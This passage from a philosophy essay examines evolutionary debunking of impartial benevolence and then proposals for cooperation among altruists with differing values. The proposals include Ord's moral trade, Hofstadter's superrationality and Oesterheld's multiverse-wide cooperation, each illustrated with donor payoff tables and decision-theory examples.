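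De Lazari-Radek and Singer applied this argument to a conflict Sidgwick never resolved, between the rationality of pursuing one's own good and the claim that everyone's good matters equally. They argued that evolution explains why people think their own interests and their children's are especially important, which undermines those convictions. But selection would not have favoured equal concern for distant strangers, who share few genes with the helper and can't return the help. They concluded that the argument doesn't undermine universal benevolence, because reason is the best explanation for it. Their case therefore depends on distant strangers being unable to return help, which is also why ordinary cooperation can't explain impartial concern.

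Guy Kahane replied in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that the argument defeats itself. Universal benevolence requires people to promote everyone's well-being, which has no content unless some things, such as suffering, are bad. Evolution explains the belief that suffering is bad at least as well as it explains favouritism, since animals that didn't mind injury would soon have died. If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit a belief, people have to give up this one too, and a benevolent person no longer knows what to prevent. If the belief can be defended despite its origin, parents may be able to defend their partiality in the same way.

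A utilitarian can answer that people know pain is bad because they feel it, not because of an instinct that might be mistaken. This is a reasonable defence of the belief about pain, but it doesn't help much with impartiality. Ann learns from her own toothache that her toothache is bad. To conclude that a stranger's toothache matters just as much, she has to accept that it makes no difference whose toothache it is, which a defender of partiality denies.

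The philosopher Sharon Street, whom Dale and Saad also discuss, argues more generally that if there were moral truths independent of what anyone thinks, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for evolved values to match them. She concludes that moral truths depend on people's own attitudes. On her view, Ann has no reason to give up either her concern about suffering or her special love for her children just because it evolved.

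## Proposals to make altruism cooperative

Many people care about strangers or animals without having decided whether reason supports that concern. But they care about different things, and donors with different causes can waste or undo much of one another's work. Several writers in and around effective altruism have suggested ways to prevent this.

### Two donors and a shared cause

Suppose Ann wants to help farm animals, Bob wants to restore cathedrals, and each has £100 to give. Both would also like cleaner air, because pollution makes livestock ill and eats away cathedrals' limestone. Each values a pound given to their own cause at 1, a pound given to the other's cause at 0, and a pound given to clean air at 0.7. The table lists Ann's value first.

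| | Bob funds clean air | Bob funds cathedrals |
|---|---|---|
| Ann funds clean air | 140, 140 | 70, 170 |
| Ann funds farm animals | 170, 70 | 100, 100 |

Ann does better by 30 if she funds farm animals, whatever Bob does, and Bob is in the same position with cathedrals. They end up with 100 each when they could have had 140, so this is another prisoner's dilemma between altruists.

Some effective altruists worry that following their movement's usual advice means defecting in such cases. The advice is to look for neglected causes, which few other people fund, because an extra pound tends to do more good there. Climate change is a common example. People with many different moral views want to limit it, and governments already spend heavily on it, so an effective altruist may decide that her money will do more good if she spends it on something that only people like her value. She then benefits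 from what others spend on the climate without contributing, which economists call free-riding.

The complaint is mainly about how effective altruists treat outsiders, since members of the movement generally expect one another to cooperate. But the same problem can arise within the movement, because every faction benefits from a good discussion forum and a habit of honest argument, and so has a reason to let the others maintain them. Choosing a neglected cause isn't always free-riding. If everyone in a valley wants flood defences and nobody funds them, a donor who does so helps the others.

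The size of the loss depends on how much people value the shared cause. If a pound for clean air were worth less than 0.5 to Ann and Bob, they would do better to fund their own causes. Many effective altruists believe that their preferred cause does at least ten times as much good as the alternatives. At a value of 0.1, sharing would give Ann and Bob only 20 each, and it would take more than ten donors with separate causes to make sharing worthwhile.

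Such donors can still waste money by competing for supporters. If Ann thinks her cause is ten times as important as Bob's, she has a strong reason to spend her £100 on persuading cathedral donors to switch. Bob then has a reason to spend his on winning them back. If he does, none of the money goes to animals or cathedrals.

### Moral trade

Ann and Bob could solve their problem by making a deal. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges people can make because their moral views differ. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about animal suffering, while Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and eats meat. She offers to give 1 per cent of her income to his cause if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul still thinks animals don't matter morally, but he is happy to accept some inconvenience if it sends several hundred dollars a year to the poor. Victoria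 roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering.

Even people who support opposing causes can benefit from a trade. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. The gifts would largely cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about which campaign is more effective. If each thinks their own side uses money twice as well as the other, Rebecca values the two campaign gifts together as much as a single $500 gift to her side. She should accept the deal if she thinks a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for her campaign.

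Trust is the main obstacle. Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Yearly checks would help, because they turn a single exchange into a repeated game. Victoria and Paul could also each put down a deposit and lose it if they cheat. Victoria would find it harder to know whether Paul would have given up meat anyway. No contract can settle that, and Paul may not know himself. If such deals became common, some people might start eating meat in the hope that somebody would pay them to stop.

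People who judge acts only by their consequences may have no reason to keep a deal that nobody can enforce, as in the single swap where Ann could do more good by cheating. Ord notes that they therefore depend more than others on penalties and reputations to trade. Someone with a rigid rule against lying and breaking promises is a safer trading partner.

Legislators routinely exchange votes, but moral trade has a short history outside politics. Around the US presidential election of 2000, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones, so that they could swap votes and each candidate would gain votes where they were more useful. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to pair donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send the matched money to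 charity. It closed before making any trades, apparently because of doubts about election law.

A trade only has to look better to the people who make it, so hens benefit from Paul's new diet only because Victoria cares about them.

### Cooperating without a deal

Suppose Ann and Bob can't communicate or sign an agreement. In 1983, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that people in their position may still have a reason to cooperate. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts his thought experiment. Twenty people each receive a letter and must reply with C or D without conferring. Each C adds $2 to everyone else's payment, and each D adds $5 to the sender's own. If all twenty reply D, they get $5 each, and if all reply C, they get $38 each. The organizer also tells them in the letter that they were chosen because they think alike.

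Hofstadter thought they should reply C, because any reasoning that persuades one of them will persuade the rest. He called this superrationality and compared it to arithmetic, where nobody chooses the answer. A pupil who works out that 507 divided by 13 is 39 can be confident that everyone else who does the sum correctly will get the same answer, although she has no influence over them.

How alike do Ann and Bob have to be? Let *q* be the chance that Bob makes the same choice as Ann, whichever choice she makes. Her expected results are:

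funding clean air: 140*q* + 70(1 − *q*) = 70 + 70*q*

funding farm animals: 100*q* + 170(1 − *q*) = 170 − 70*q*

Clean air is better if *q* is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, Ann can expect 133 from clean air and 107 from farm animals. At 50 per cent, when her choice is no evidence of Bob's, she can expect 105 from clean air and 135 from farm animals.

This calculation conflicts with causal decision theory, under which people should choose the act with the best effects. Ann's choice has no effect on Bob's, and he may have posted his cheque yesterday. If he sent it to the clean air campaign, she gets 170 by funding animals and 140 by joining him. If he sent it to a cathedral, she gets 100 by funding animals and 70 by funding clean air. On this view, if Ann gave to clean air, she would give up 30 to get good news about Bob without making him any more generous.

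The usual reply is to imagine that Bob is a copy of Ann who differs only in his choice of cause. If both minds follow the same steps, they can't reach different answers, so the results of 170 and 70 can't occur, and it seems odd for Ann to base her decision on them. Evidential decision theory avoids this because under it people choose the act with the best expected outcome, given that they have chosen it.

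Lukas Gloor offers another reply in *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* (MSR stands for multiverse-wide superrationality), from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group concerned with reducing suffering. Critics say that Ann changes only her prediction about Bob, not what he was going to do. Gloor answers that in a universe governed by laws, flicking a light switch doesn't change what was going to happen either. This is less convincing than the example of the copy, because a causal theorist can say that the light would have stayed off if nobody had touched the switch, whereas Bob's cheque would have gone to the same place even if Ann had changed her mind.

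Treating choices as evidence can also seem to lead to bad decisions. Suppose a gene makes people likely to chew gum and likely to die of throat abscesses, while chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of those who chew gum die, compared with 99 per cent of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum makes everyone safer, but it is also a sign of having the gene, so an evidential theorist apparently has to refuse it. Oesterheld replies that a gene's influence on a choice is different from the link between two minds that work through the same problem. Under some decision theories, it is rational both to chew the gum and to cooperate with a copy.

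The argument from copies is strong, but it applies to few real people. Oesterheld himself thinks the conditions for superrationality usually don't hold on Earth, partly because people know too much about one another. Suppose a postal worker who is almost never wrong tells one of the twenty participants that eighteen of the others will reply D. The participant's own reply then gives her almost no further evidence about theirs, so she has little reason to choose C unless she committed to it beforehand.

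### Donors on other worlds

Oesterheld's own proposal concerns agents who are too far apart ever to meet. The universe is probably much larger than the part people can observe, and it may be infinite. If so, it probably contains many intelligent beings who think about such choices much as Ann does but care about other things. They can't affect one another, but each can do things nearby that the others would value, if the others care what happens far away.

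For example, someone who wants only to reduce suffering might live in a world with little suffering left. She can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 to her, or help build a society rich in art, science and friendship, which is worth 100 to people with other values. Elsewhere, someone who mainly loves art might live in a world that has plenty of art but also much misery that she could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has reason to expect that if she promotes the other's values, the other will promote hers.

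Ann needed a close resemblance when there was only one Bob, but a weak one can be enough when there are many distant donors. Suppose that these donors come in pairs, one with Ann's aims and one with Bob's, and that her giving to clean air makes it one percentage point more likely that each of them will do the same. Every additional donor like Bob who funds clean air is worth 70 to Ann, and every additional donor like herself who does so sets her cause back by 30. Each pair is therefore worth 0.01 × (70 − 30), or 0.4, on average. Seventy-five pairs would make up for the 30 that she gives up, and any more would be a gain. Oesterheld points out that if there were a billion agents with a link this weak, ten million more of them would cooperate.

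The conclusion depends on what proportion of the agents who reason like Ann share her goals. If more than 70 per cent do, her cause loses more from their generosity than it gains from everyone else's, and she should keep funding animal causes. Oesterheld argues that how people make decisions is largely independent of what they value, so she should expect plenty of partners with other aims. Gloor treats this as an open question. Another difficulty is that if an infinite universe already contains an infinite amount of good, no act seems to add to the total. Anyone who wants to maximize the total good faces this problem, with or without distant partners.

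Researchers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. CLR's *Overview* lists later work on it, including mathematical models, but adds that the idea is not one of the group's current research priorities.

### Finding out what the others want

Ann could help Bob because she knew that he wanted clean air. Nobody knows what distant agents want, so people can't act on the proposal without an account of those agents' values. Oesterheld suggests studying biological and cultural evolution to see what evolved beings are likely to care about. Gloor would start with the values people hold on Earth, since the values of a civilization chosen at random probably resemble those of at least some others.

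Yudkowsky's claim that values are fragile is an obvious objection. If leaving out boredom would ruin an otherwise accurate description of human values, acting on guesses about what strangers on other planets value seems unlikely to do those strangers any good. Oesterheld agrees that human values are complex, but he thinks a future of endlessly repeated happiness would still be much better than one full of suffering.

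Oesterheld also points out that a helper doesn't have to satisfy one particular species. The values of evolved beings may lie so close together that help that misses one species' values still suits another, or so far apart that it is no use to anyone. He suspects that the gaps are not completely empty, because a large enough universe would contain many variations on every moral code.

Once they had some idea of one another's values, cooperators would all try to maximize the same weighted sum:

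*U* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*U*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*U*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*U*<sub>n</sub>

Each *U*<sub>i</sub> on the right measures how well an outcome satisfies one agent's values. The formula has the same form as Harsanyi's, but Oesterheld chooses the weights to give everyone a reason to join. Giving everybody's preferences equal weight could fail to do this, because a millionaire who compromised with a beggar would spend half her resources on the beggar's wishes and get little in return. Oesterheld therefore proposes weights that would make everyone gain equally, perhaps adjusted for the resources behind each set of values.

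Each cooperator helps whichever values she can help most, including those of agents who could never help her, and expects others to do the same rather than repay her directly.

The formula is short, but writing out everything it refers to could take volumes. A utilitarian who joined the compromise would start with one value and then work for many, each with its own weight. If enough cooperators cared about rare species or the proper treatment of corpses, she would have to take those into account too. This kind of cooperation makes the aims a person works toward more complicated, so values don't necessarily become simpler as they become more cooperative.

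In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Gloor concludes that people can't calculate the ideal compromise even roughly and should follow simple rules instead. One is to help other value systems when this takes little sacrifice and does them a lot of good, and to avoid harming them for a small gain. He also warns against "superrationalizing", or following a rule that secretly favours one's own side while imagining that everyone else will adopt it. For example, supporters of a popular cause might decide that everybody should work on whatever most people want. Supporters of an obscure cause have an obvious reason to choose a different rule, so the first group can't treat its own choice as evidence that the second will choose the same way.

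Gloor is not convinced that the theory has strong practical implications. The theory's safest advice is close to ordinary consideration for others, which doesn't require any view about distant planets.

### Minimal and ambitious morality

Gloor gives a more down-to-earth reason for such consideration in *Population ethics without axiology*. He doubts that there is an objectively correct axiology, or theory of what is valuable in itself. He distinguishes minimal morality, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk", from ambitious morality, which means trying to do the most altruistic thing possible. Under minimal morality, everyone should respect other people's interests and goals, and perhaps help when it is easy, while ambitious morality is for people who want to do more.

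Gloor thinks that ambitious morality has several defensible versions, just as athletic fitness means different things to a sprinter and a marathon runner. The versions differ most over people who don't yet exist. One person might campaign against having children, while another wants as many happy people as possible to exist. Gloor would let both try to persuade others by civil means, but he wouldn't let either override the settled wishes of existing people, for example by killing someone to spare them future suffering.

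This arrangement lets people cooperate without first agreeing on what is good, and their own values can be as complicated as they like. A commenter on the essay thought that welfare might depend on a mix of pleasure, preferences and how humanlike a being is, and Gloor agreed that someone could hold such a view and still follow minimal morality.

Gloor admits that he hasn't determined how much minimal morality requires. It presumably rules out lying to Bob's donors. It is much less clear whether it requires Ann to give up 30 for clean air, which is the kind of sacrifice the free-riding argument is about. Someone who believes in an objective axiology may also see less reason to accommodate people who reject it, although they could still trade with those people.

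### Values or strategies?

Moral trade and superrationality are strategies for people who already have values. Paul gives up meat without coming to care about animals. Oesterheld makes the same point with an example where pure sadists play the letter game for hours of torturing a victim instead of dollars. If they reason alike, cooperating is the superrational choice, and the victim suffers more as a result.

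We can tell a cooperative value from a cooperative strategy by asking what a person would do if cooperating no longer advanced their own goals. Suppose Ann learns that there are no other worlds and that Bob has already given his £100 to a cathedral. If she was cooperating only to advance her own cause, she now has no reason to fund clean air, because farm animals are worth 100 to her and clean air only 70. If she also values accommodating Bob's aims, she still has some reason to fund clean air. Gloor says minimal morality involves being nice even when nobody is expected to return the favour, so it is closer to a cooperative value than the other proposals.

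A strategy may turn into a value over time. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if they start for the wrong reasons. After ten years of vegetarian dinners, Paul might begin to care what happens to animals, a value he didn't have when he made the deal. Ord gives no evidence of how often this happens.
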